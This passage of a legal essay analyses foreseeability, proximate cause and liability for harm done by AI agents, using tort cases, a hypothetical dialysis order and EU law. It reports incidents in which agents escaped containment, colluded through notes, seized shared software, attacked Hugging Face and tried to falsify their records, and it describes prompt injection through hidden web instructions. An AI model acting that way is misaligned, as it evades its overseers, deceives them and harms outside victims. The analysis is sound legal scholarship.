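In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin warning lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps into the tent. The lamp fell down the hole, its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords reversed that decision. The Lords held that the workers should have foreseen that a child might be burned by an unguarded lamp, as this child was. Lord Reid reasoned that a known source of danger had caused the accident, so the unforeseeable way it happened was no defence.

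The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner* (1964). A factory worker let an asbestos-cement lid slip into a cauldron of molten cyanide salts at about 800°C. A minute or two later, a chemical change in the lid produced steam, and the cauldron erupted over Doughty, who was nearby. Nobody had known that such a lid could react like this. Doughty's lawyers relied on *Hughes*, arguing that his employer should have foreseen that a falling lid might splash someone, and that the eruption was only another way for hot liquid to reach him. The judges disagreed because they considered an eruption a different kind of accident from a splash, and the employer won.

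Both claimants suffered burns from something that everyone knew could burn. The boy would have lost if the House of Lords had described his accident as an explosion of paraffin vapour, and Doughty would have won if the Court of Appeal had described his as burns from molten salts. The cases still differ in what people knew beforehand. The workers had reason to guard the lamp because they knew it could burn someone, but nobody had reason to take precautions with the lid because nobody knew it could make the molten salts erupt. An employer who hears of the eruption no longer has that excuse and must keep such lids away from molten salts.

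A later case, *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), is closer to what agents do. A London council had left a rotting boat on the grass beside a block of flats. Two teenage boys jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and broke his back. The council admitted that it should have removed the boat, because a child might climb aboard and fall through the deck, but argued that this accident was of a different kind. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords found the council liable because it was foreseeable that children would meddle with the boat and hurt themselves somehow. Lord Hoffmann added that nobody should underestimate children's ingenuity in finding unexpected ways to do mischief. A developer that knows its agents are ingenious at getting round obstacles is in much the same position as the council.

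### The risk standard

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts offers a way to choose how to describe the harm a person must be able to foresee. Under section 29, a person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made her conduct wrongful. In one illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, and the child drops it on her own foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

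A court that applies this standard lists the dangers that a careful person would have acted on, then checks whether one of them produced the injury. This explains the results in *Hughes* and *Doughty* without having to decide in the abstract whether an explosion is a kind of fire. But lawyers can still disagree about which dangers belong on the list. In *Jolley*, the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords might both have claimed to apply the risk standard, with the Court of Appeal listing "falling through the deck" and the House of Lords listing "getting hurt while playing with the boat".

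Section 34 extends the same rule to intervening events. When a force of nature or another person's independent act also contributes to the harm, the defendant remains liable if the harm came from a risk that made his conduct careless. A warehouse guard who leaves the door unlocked is still liable for a burglary, because the risk of burglary is what made leaving it unlocked careless.

### Tools, websites and strangers as a superseding cause

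Karnow wanted courts to treat the misjudgements of his imagined air traffic network as a superseding cause, like an unexpected storm. Defendants can make a stronger version of this argument about today's agents when other people's actions contributed to the harm. Suppose a criminal alters a supplier's web page, and a company's purchasing agent copies the page's hidden instructions into an order. An agent at a second company reads the order, follows the instructions and deletes that company's customer records. The purchasing company had tested its agent thoroughly, and the agent had never done anything like this. The harm also required a crime, a supplier with weak security, and a second company that let its agent obey text in an order form, none of which the purchasing company controlled. Courts have traditionally been more willing to excuse a defendant when a stranger's deliberate crime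 intervened than when an ordinary accident did.

Several legal scholars think that such cases will be hard to handle under the law. *Acting with AI* (2026) says that when a person asks a model to draft an e-mail, the chain from request to result is short and easy to follow, whereas agents produce long, branching and partly opaque chains. Huberman warns that harm caused by learning machines may be impossible to trace to wrongful conduct by a designer, manufacturer or user. According to Abungu, Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland similarly argue that even when a person made an error in handling an AI system, the system's unforeseeable behaviour often breaks the causal link between the error and the harm.

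Under the risk standard, the argument depends on why the purchasing company was careless, if it was. The obvious reason would be that it let an agent read strangers' pages and send text to other companies without checking for hidden instructions. The criminal then did what such a check is meant to prevent, so his crime does not excuse the company, just as the burglar does not excuse the guard. The complexity of the route makes no difference. If the company had made every check that a careful company would make, it would win because it was not careless, not because something superseded its carelessness.

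The defence still works when the harm falls outside the risk that made the conduct careless. Suppose the research group leader carelessly lets her agent send a confidential draft to a stranger, who reads it on his phone while driving and hits a cyclist. Her carelessness is a cause in fact of the accident, but the defence applies because preventing road accidents is not the reason people should protect confidential drafts.

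Courts have sometimes found an injury foreseeable even when a very strange chain of events led to it. Abungu lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons a claim can fail at the proximate cause stage. But in the old railway case that Abungu cites for this, a collision sent an engine round a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable. In another case on the same list, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. The court found that death foreseeable too.

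An agent's own surprising action is also unlikely to count as an independent act, because the defendant set the agent to work. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents that prompted one another to act all belonged to OpenAI, although other things, such as login credentials that strangers had left exposed, came from outside.

### How generally to describe what an agent did

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes on catastrophic risks from AI, wants courts to ask only whether a developer could reasonably have anticipated the general type of risk. Abungu notes that Weil applies this test to proximate cause. Weil would also go further than negligence law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* treats the need to prove negligence as one of the shortcomings of current law.

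Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion about existing law. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, not the particular injury. Herbosch thinks these categories are clear, because everyone knows that AI systems can make mistakes and the task usually makes the likely harm obvious. For example, a system that reads scans may misread one, and a self-driving car may hit somebody. Herbosch therefore treats reliance on an agent like any other risk a person decides to take, and asks whether it was reasonable to rely on that agent for that task with that much supervision.

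Abungu proposes changing how judges decide whether a developer owed a duty of care. In states where judges examine the particular facts before finding a duty, a developer may get a claim dismissed early by arguing that nobody could have predicted the precise failure. Abungu imagines a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer might say that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Under the proposal, the judge would find a duty as long as the patient suffered a personal injury through the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of the developer's agent. The jury would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the particular harm was foreseeable enough, and the developer could present its argument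 about the chain of events to them.

An obvious reply is that a broad enough description makes every harm foreseeable. The attack on Hugging Face fits all of these:

- AI agents may cause somebody a loss.
- Agents that can attack software may break into computers outside the test.
- Agents may work together to break into a company that might hold records of their tests.
- On 11 July, agents will use a flaw in a Hugging Face server to run their own commands there.

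Nobody could have foreseen the events of 11 July, although anybody could have foreseen that agents might cause some kind of loss. If foreseeing some kind of loss were enough, the foreseeability requirement would exclude no claims, and a developer could escape liability only by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whose objection Abungu discusses, argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to produce extra precautions, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that deterrence isn't the only aim, since injured people also need access to a remedy, and that developers might respond with generally safer designs. The first answer is an argument for compensation without fault and gives no reason to treat an unforeseeable harm as foreseeable.

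The risk standard suggests a better test, which is that a description is specific enough when a careful person can tell from it what precautions to take. From "agents may cause a loss", the only precaution that follows is not using agents, but from "agents may break into outside computers", a developer can tell that it should test the isolation, watch the traffic and have somebody ready to stop the run. Adding that the agents may cooperate, or that they may want their test records, would make some of these measures more urgent, but a developer could take them without knowing either fact. Esper and Keating themselves say that a rule about duty must be general enough to guide future conduct, and this test also keeps the rule from becoming too general to do so.

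Herbosch's confidence that people can foresee the category of harm is easier to share for narrow systems than for agents that can use any website. Herbosch argues that current systems are limited to specific tasks, which makes their harms easy to identify, but concedes that more autonomous and general AI might behave so surprisingly that even the category of harm becomes unpredictable. This concession matters more now than it did in 2025, because a shop agent that can e-mail anyone can commit libel as well as lose money on tungsten. Even so, the incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly belong to familiar categories, such as unauthorised access, bad bargains and false statements. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was odd, but Anthropic had already given the model a list of things not to do on websites. Someone who writes such a list has foreseen that an agent might misuse a web page, even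 if the list doesn't mention the particular web form that the agent misused.

English law may lead to much the same result. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, publishes non-binding statements on how existing law applies to new technology. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, it considers a developer or user of an AI system liable for harm that the system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is and how closely people should supervise it. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because such a model has so many possible uses. Abungu would treat the model's generality as a much weaker reason to protect the developer from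 liability.

### Whether developers choose the unpredictability

Abungu favours injured people mainly because developers bring unpredictability on themselves. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but leaves out where the water comes from. Computer scientists call this abstraction. Abungu, following Andrew Selbst and colleagues, uses the term "abstraction choice" for a decision about what to leave out. Developers of large neural networks specify a goal and let training find internal rules that achieve it. They could use decision trees or written rules, which people can read, but they prefer networks because networks perform better. Abungu concludes that the resulting opacity comes from the developers' own choices, and that they should not be able to use it to avoid liability.

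As an argument about opacity, this proves less than it seems to. A decision tree cannot answer a stranger's e-mail or navigate an unfamiliar website. For most of what agents do, no readable model would work, so the choice is whether to build the agent at all. People are responsible for that choice too, but a careful person might well decide to build it. Abungu considers the objection that the whole industry uses such networks and rightly answers that courts can find a whole industry's custom careless, but a court would still need a reason to find this particular custom careless.

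Abungu made this argument about the technology itself, but it works better for surroundings. The coffee machine already fits, because its designer left out the supply of water, which is part of the machine's surroundings. The decision to connect an agent to the open internet is also much easier to separate from the rest of the design than the decision to use a neural network. The same model can work with a fixed form or with free text, with or without permission to send mail, and on ten approved websites or on all of them. Anthropic could have blocked form submissions and kept nearly everything it wanted from the exercise. A person who decided against an easy restriction that would have left the agent useful chose the extra unpredictability in a way that the builder of a neural network mostly did not.

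Abungu's proposal covers only developers, but the person who connects an agent to the internet is often not its developer. Choosing unpredictability is also not careless in itself. A shopkeeper who opens her doors to the public can't predict who will come in, but few would say she should keep them shut. She can no longer claim that she could not have known strangers would behave unpredictably, but whether she took sensible precautions is a separate question. Similarly, if a thief uses a stolen account to send the research group leader's agent an ordinary request for a draft, a leak to an impostor is a foreseeable kind of harm, but the leader may have done everything a careful person would do to prevent it.

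### Blame for imposing a risk

Moral blame does not have to follow the law. Matthias requires knowledge of the particular facts surrounding an action, and in a footnote he rules out statistical knowledge as a substitute. He has a point about single events. An owner who expects about three failures in three million tasks does not know which tasks will fail, so it would be unfair to blame her for not stopping a particular one.

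But she also made an earlier decision, to run three million tasks, and the failure rate was one of the particular facts surrounding that decision. Cardi's drunk drivers don't know where they will lose control, or whether they will at all, but people still blame them for setting out. Similarly, an owner who knowingly exposes others to a risk can be to blame for doing so, even though she could not have predicted which of them it would hurt. Herbosch's account of reliance as risk-taking has the same structure, as does Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon.

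Matthias could answer that blame for imposing a risk doesn't explain who is responsible for the injury itself, because that blame is the same whether or not anyone gets hurt. A drunk driver who kills two teenagers and one who hits a mailbox took the same risk, and philosophers disagree about whether the first is more to blame or only less lucky. If luck should make no difference to blame, then blame for the risk is all there is to assign, and there is no responsibility gap. If luck should make a difference, then the driver who killed is responsible for the deaths, and Matthias would need to explain why the owner of an agent is different. Either way, the owner's inability to predict the particular failure doesn't excuse her.

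A more serious difficulty is that imposing a risk is often acceptable. A bus company knows that some passengers will get hurt over many millions of journeys, but it does nothing wrong by running buses with good brakes and trained drivers. We therefore can't assign blame from a failure rate without judging whether the risk was reasonable. Hand's formula is one way to judge this, but Keating rejects it for physical injury. Abungu reports that Keating thinks people should avert physical harm as far as they reasonably can, because avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits. On that view, the owner of a hospital agent might have to pay for a safeguard that costs more than the injuries it prevents.

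Blame also depends on whether the owner's estimate of the failure rate was still correct. If her tests showed one failure in a million and the surroundings later raised the rate tenfold, she knowingly imposed only the smaller risk. She is to blame for the increase if she had reason to keep checking and didn't. Legal liability and moral blame can differ here. A court compares her with a careful person in her position, so a beginner who has never heard that web pages can carry hidden instructions may be liable. She is also morally to blame only if she should have informed herself before giving an agent access to other people's records.

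### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of prediction. The owner of a dog that bites without warning can't say whom it will bite or when, but she can foresee that it will bite someone if she lets it run loose in a park. California needs only the more general kind of prediction, that agents with these skills might attack outside computers if they got out.

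The unpredictability even supports the charge that the harm was foreseeable, though not by itself. Claudius's unpredictable behaviour with tungsten cubes gave nobody a reason to expect a cyberattack. But California adds that OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws in computer networks and often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. A company that knows this about a model but can't predict when it will act this way has a strong reason to contain it at all times.

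It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have known that its containment was weak. The state describes the testing environment as flawed and exploitable, but the flaws in Artifactory, the shared software through which the agents reached the internet, were previously unknown. Still, everyone in computer security expects complicated software to contain undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI was testing these very agents on their ability to exploit flaws. That weakens any comparison OpenAI could make with Doughty's lid, which nobody had any reason to suspect. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources. Negligence law covers both, but ignoring a sign, which implies that somebody at OpenAI knew, is usually more blameworthy than missing one, which implies only that somebody should have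 known.

California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, not negligence, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. A public nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with a shared public interest such as safety, and California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety. The state could prove that a statement was misleading without proving that anyone could have foreseen the attack. A court could therefore decide the whole case without ruling on what a developer must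 be able to foresee to be negligent.

A victim suing for negligence would face other obstacles. Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss, and Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, which nobody suffered in this attack. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, and that they let such cases go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Both rules would probably apply to a model that breaks into a company's servers.

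OpenAI has said publicly that it published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, it also objects that California seems to be singling out one company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but it would weaken any argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the danger, because a careful laboratory would have expected a danger that every major laboratory has identified.

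The state is using OpenAI's openness against it in court, citing the company's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding the details. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A foreseeability test adds to the problem because a company that studies its agents' failures creates evidence that it foresaw the next one. Courts reduce the incentive to avoid such studies by also holding people liable for what they should have known, but what a company wrote down is much easier to prove than what it should have discovered. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' investigations beforehand.

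The lawsuit has barely begun. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was still presenting the allegations to the public in his newsletter on 22 November, and the press had reported no ruling by then. A public interest law group has also sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the group can prove that, it will not need to argue about what OpenAI should have foreseen.

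## Which party is in a position to foresee the harm

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI filled almost every role. It had trained the models, written the agents' instructions, set the test and run the shared software. The roles are more divided for most commercial agents. One company trains the model, and another deploys an agent that runs on it. Other companies own the tools and websites the agent uses, an employee or customer tells it what to do, and it deals with agents that belong to strangers. Each party knows things the others don't, so a harm may be foreseeable to only one of them, or only to somebody who could combine what they all know.

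### What each party can observe, test and change

The model developer knows most about the model. It can run the model on millions of inputs, study its internal workings and retrain it. If it keeps records of use, it can also notice a mistake that recurs among many customers. But it usually doesn't know what tools a customer will connect or what happens after the agent's request reaches somebody else's computer. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, expect providers to resist liability because they cannot quantify risks that depend on how other people use their products.

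The business that deploys the agent chooses its tools, permissions and spending limits, and decides how closely people supervise it. It can read the agent's logs, test the agent on its own suppliers' websites and switch it off. It also knows better than the developer what harm a mistake would cause. But it usually cannot retrain the model, and it may learn that a supplier's website has changed only when the agent makes an error.

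A company that provides a tool knows when the tool will change. It can test the new version, postpone its release, or keep the old version running for a while. It sees the requests but often can't tell whether a person or an agent sent them, and it doesn't see the instructions behind them. A platform on which many agents work together may see much more. Gabison and Xian think the platform's liability should depend on how much control it has over the agents, for example whether it monitors their behaviour.

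The user knows what she wants and can check the result if the agent shows it to her in time. Gabison and Xian doubt that users can usually recognise a defect in an agent, or correct one if they do. If the agent directs other agents, the user may communicate only with that agent and never see what it tells the others.

Finally, the operator of another agent can test that agent with strange requests and limit how it responds to them. But when a real request arrives, the operator sees only the request, which may look the same whether the sender intended it or made a mistake.

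Every party on this list can change something. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that courts struggle mainly because many people's actions contribute to the harm, not because people have lost control of the machine. Kim warns that lawmakers who think of AI as autonomous and unpredictable will underestimate what people could have done to prevent an accident. The warning is fair, but a party will use its control only if it has some reason to think it should.

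### An order for dialysis fluid

Suppose a chain of kidney clinics uses an agent to order dialysis fluid. On Monday the chain's stock manager tells the agent to keep two weeks' supply in every clinic. On Tuesday night the supplier updates its ordering tool, and the quantity box now counts cases of 12 bags instead of single bags. On Wednesday the agent needs 480 bags, enters 480 as usual, and orders 5,760 bags.

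A logistics company uses its own agent to divide the supplier's stock among its customers. The agent treats the huge order as a sign of a coming shortage, so it reserves the remaining stock for large hospitals and cancels a delivery to a small independent clinic. On Friday the clinic has to send a patient home untreated, and she becomes seriously ill.

| Party | The tool changes | The agent orders too much | The other agent reacts |
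|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Had no way to know | Could have measured how often the model misses a change of unit | Did not know the other agent existed |
| Clinic chain | Could have known if the supplier gave notice | Could have noticed an order 12 times the usual size | Could have guessed that a huge order might leave others short |
| Supplier | Knew the date and the new unit | Could have compared the order with earlier ones | Could have asked how the logistics company handles shortages |
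| Stock manager | Had no reason to know | Could have seen the total if the agent had asked her | Had no way to know |
| Logistics company | Could have known if the supplier gave notice | Saw a large order but not the mistake | Could have learned from tests that its agent cancels small deliveries |

Nobody could have predicted the whole sequence, but each step was foreseeable to somebody. A small calculation shows how much depends on who holds which piece of information. For any one order, let $c$ be the probability that the tool has changed its unit since the last order. Let $m$ be the probability that the agent then orders the wrong quantity, and $r$ the probability that the logistics agent responds by cancelling another customer's delivery. Then

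$$P(\text{cancelled delivery}) = c\,m\,r.$$

Suppose that such a change precedes one order in 10,000, that $m$ is 30% and that $r$ is 50%. A developer that has measured $m$ and can estimate $c$ would expect three wrong orders in 100,000, but it would not know that any of them might leave a patient without her treatment. The supplier knows that $c$ is 1 on Wednesday morning. If it also knew the other two figures, it would expect three cancelled deliveries for every 20 orders that such agents placed that day.

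The developer would therefore consider the accident unlikely, while a supplier with everyone's figures would consider it likely. Sharing a single fact might have prevented it. If the developer had published $m$, the supplier would have had a strong reason to keep the old quantity box for a few more weeks. If the supplier had announced the change beforehand, the clinic chain could have paused its agent and checked the first order.

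Two parties could have prevented the harm without learning anything from the others. The clinic chain could have set a limit on orders of, say, twice the usual amount, and the logistics company could have required a person to approve any cancelled delivery of medical supplies. Neither company needed to foresee the new quantity box. If negligence law requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, these two companies are in the weakest position, because it is obvious that patients may suffer when medical supplies are badly ordered or allocated. The supplier is in a similar position if it changed the unit without notice. The developer has a better defence unless its model missed such changes unusually often, and the stock manager acted almost exactly as a careful person would have.

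### The incentive to avoid looking

The developer in this example may never have measured $m$. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the people best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour have the least incentive to look for it. Only the developer of a closed model can study it thoroughly, but such studies take time and money in a competitive industry, and few laws now reward a company for doing them or publishing the results. Rane mentions a lawsuit over a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in which the defence said for a long time that it did not have the data showing the cause. The claimants eventually hired a forensic expert to recover it.

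In Rane's view, users cannot make up for this because they judge a machine as they would judge a person. A person who speaks well about a subject usually understands it, but language models learn partly from human raters, who may reward an answer because it sounds right even when it is false. Other systems do well in tests for reasons nobody expects. One image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise the snow behind them.

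Rane wants courts to presume that an AI system behaves less predictably than a person, and that nobody should use one where its decisions could seriously harm people. Looking for problems would help a company's defence, because it could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full account of how its system behaves and having outsiders test it on a representative sample of real uses. It would also have to give those outsiders the data and code they need to check the results, and review the system again before using it for a new purpose.

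The argument about incentives is plausible, but Rane overstates the secrecy. Rane writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish tests of how their systems go wrong. But much of what outsiders know about the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 comes from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, although the companies choose what to include. Rane also cites an agent's decision to stock tungsten cubes in Anthropic's office shop as behaviour that no person could be expected to foresee. Anthropic's employees had asked for the cubes, however, and it is not very surprising that a shop agent would stock what its customers request.

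The proposal also concentrates on developers, who often lack the relevant fact. No developer can test a model on a change that a supplier has not yet made, and a sample of real uses stops being representative when the surroundings change. Other parties have the same incentive not to look. The supplier may avoid finding a reason to postpone the update if it doesn't ask how its customers' agents will read the new quantity box, and it can say later that it never knew. Rane's presumption against dangerous uses might not have helped the patient either, because the clinic chain probably thought of ordering supplies as office work.

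Liability without fault would remove part of this incentive. A company that has to pay whether or not it could have foreseen the harm does not increase its liability by looking for problems, and may save money by finding them early. It might still keep the results to itself to avoid frightening its customers.

### An investigator's surprise and earlier warnings

Specialists can be surprised too. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, has described what she got wrong before the investigation began. She supposed from OpenAI's first public statement that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She had read that agents were leaving notes for each other, but thought this might be a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves. She also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks,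 and didn't expect any of them to sacrifice their own results for the group. The investigators didn't discover how hard the agents had tried to falsify their records until the second-to-last day of the investigation.

The person who made these mistakes had seen only a short public account of the event, which had already happened. The mistakes are good evidence that the scale and details were hard to guess, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen an attack of this kind, because other researchers had warned of similar behaviour. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues warned of collusion between agents, and Gabison and Xian identified both collusion and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Gabison and Xian also suggested that courts might come to treat the use of many agents together as a risky activity and impose liability without fault.

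But Gabison and Xian also thought that systems of a hundred or more agents would not become practical or widespread soon, because they would be too expensive and unreliable. They meant groups that somebody assembles on purpose, whereas OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately. They foresaw this kind of harm but, like Cotra, did not expect it on this scale.

OpenAI was better placed to foresee the harm than any of these researchers. Its agents had left notes for one another in May and had taken control of the shared software in late June, and outsiders knew about neither. Published warnings gave every developer a general reason to check whether its agents could communicate, and the notes gave OpenAI a specific reason as well. Whether a careful company would have read the notes in time has to be judged from OpenAI's monitoring, not from an outside expert's surprise. Since July, every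 developer that runs many agents has also had the specific warning.

### Sorting cases by the record of the interaction

*Acting with AI* accepts that general foreseeability of harm can establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't determine how to divide the fault among several parties. It proposes that courts divide the fault by reading the agent's log and classifying the step that caused the harm.

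The proposal distinguishes three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. To tell these apart, a court would ask four questions about the log:

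- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something irreversible, legally binding or likely to affect outsiders without asking first?

One of the proposal's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Because the agent chose how to pursue his goal, *Acting with AI* compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer may then be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without asking him. If an agent instead pursues an aim of its own, the developer would be liable for a defective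 design, even without being at fault.

This works well for the dialysis order, up to a point. The order served the stock manager's goal and was within the agent's permissions, so it counts as collaborative planning. She would probably not be liable, and the court would ask why the agent could place an order 12 times the usual size without asking her. But the clinic chain's log ends when the order leaves, and the logistics agent's log belongs to another company. Classifying each agent's step separately also doesn't determine how a court should split the damages between the two companies. *Acting with AI* concedes that the evidence will become more complicated when agents delegate to one another.

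*Acting with AI* proposes a rule about records that is useful in any case. The party that may be liable often controls the log, so under this rule courts could treat missing or selective records as evidence against whoever should have kept them. That would give companies a reason to record what happened even when the record might hurt them.

### Many responsible parties instead of none

If a court cannot separate the parties' contributions, Gabison and Xian expect it to use joint and several liability, which makes each party liable for the whole loss. The patient could then sue whichever company was able to pay, without having to work out how much each had contributed, and that company could try to recover shares from the others. But claimants will tend to sue the richest company, which may not be the one that could most easily have prevented the harm.

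Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, gives a moral argument for a similar conclusion. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the family again. Kiener concludes that the driver owes them an answer, even if he can only tell them that he took every care. More generally, he argues that people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

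On this view, many people are responsible for an accident with an AI system. The engineers, testers, managers and users who contributed to it must all answer for it, and none can use the others as an excuse. Someone whose work played no part is not responsible, even if that work would have caused the same accident a moment later. Kiener thinks having so many responsible people creates a different problem, because in practice nobody can make them all answer, and choosing a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that a suitable person can solve this by volunteering to take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold her to account.

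Kiener's account depends on foresight more than it seems to. The driver could not foresee this accident, but he was obliged to guard against accidents because everyone knows that lorries can hit people. An obligation to guard against a kind of harm makes sense only if somebody could have thought of that kind of harm. The logistics company clearly had such an obligation towards patients. It is less clear that the model developer did, unless one describes the harm very broadly. The patient may also need compensation more than an answer. For compensation, joint and several liability partly solves Kiener's problem, because choosing one company is less arbitrary if it can make the others contribute.

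### Paying victims without finding the cause

*Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2021), a book by the lawyers Beckers and Teubner, proposes vicarious liability for autonomous software agents, so that a company would be liable for its agent much as it would for an employee. Where a person and an AI system work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the enterprise would be liable. A collective fund would pay for harm caused by interconnected AI systems. In *Responsibility for algorithmic misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner reject both a single rule for all AI harm and a separate rule for every industry.

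The fund suits a system like Alef, Karnow's imagined air traffic network, where nobody could say which program had caused an accident. It is less obviously right for the dialysis order, where two agents were connected but the companies' records would show what each did. A court could therefore hold each company liable for its own agent without the fund. The difficult cases are those in which tracing the cause would cost the victim more than her claim is worth.

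Karnow had proposed something similar in 1996, which he called the Turing Registry. A developer would submit an agent for examination and pay a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence and with the variety of situations it might encounter. The registry would add an encrypted certificate to the agent. Airlines, hotels and other businesses would admit only certified agents to their computers, so developers would have to take part. Karnow imagines a booking agent that reserves five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution. If a certified agent like this was a cause in fact of the damage, the registry would pay without inquiring into fault or proximate cause.

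Karnow saw several difficulties. Programs that copy and alter themselves are hard to identify, so he suggested attaching the certificate to every message they send. People outside the network might not be covered, for example if Alef took a neighbourhood's electricity for its own computers. The registry might also limit payment to immediate damage. The patient who missed her treatment might then not be paid, because several steps separate her illness from the order. Such a limit would restrict claims much as proximate cause does, though a contract would at least state it in advance.

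The registry also conflicts with Karnow's own argument that nobody could foresee what such agents would do. He thinks the registry could set premiums because the risk of using an agent is predictable, like other insured risks. If so, a developer that receives a quotation learns roughly how dangerous its agent is. It still can't predict the particular accident, but it can no longer claim that it had no idea of the risk. The premiums also have to reflect the agent's surroundings. An agent that is cheap to insure in a closed network might become expensive once its owner connects it to strangers' agents.

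### Three statutes and the cases they leave out

Legislators have so far made narrower changes. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider, among other things, how other products that people are likely to use with it, including those connected to it, could reasonably be foreseen to affect it.

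This rule fits the dialysis case well. Anyone who sells a purchasing agent should expect ordering tools to change, so the patient could argue that an agent that doesn't check the unit is defective. Courts may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The draft that Kim discusses also had easing the claimant's burden of proof as a main aim. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That test doesn't depend on what the company itself knew, so a company gains nothing by avoiding research.

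Only individuals can claim under the directive, and mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not compensate the small clinic for lost income, and Hugging Face could not use it. It also does not usually apply to a business that deploys a sound agent carelessly, such as a clinic chain that sets no limit on orders. Claims against such a business depend on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make those claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

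The EU AI Act, a safety law that applies in stages, requires the provider of a system it classes as high-risk to assess the dangers of the system's intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers must therefore predict kinds of harm before anyone is hurt, including harm that comes from some of an agent's surroundings. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and an agent that orders supplies is probably not one. The Act also does not provide compensation for victims. Rane notes that an approved system needs a new assessment if it changes significantly or somebody uses it for a different purpose. A supplier's new quantity box changes neither the agent nor its purpose, so it would probably not trigger one.

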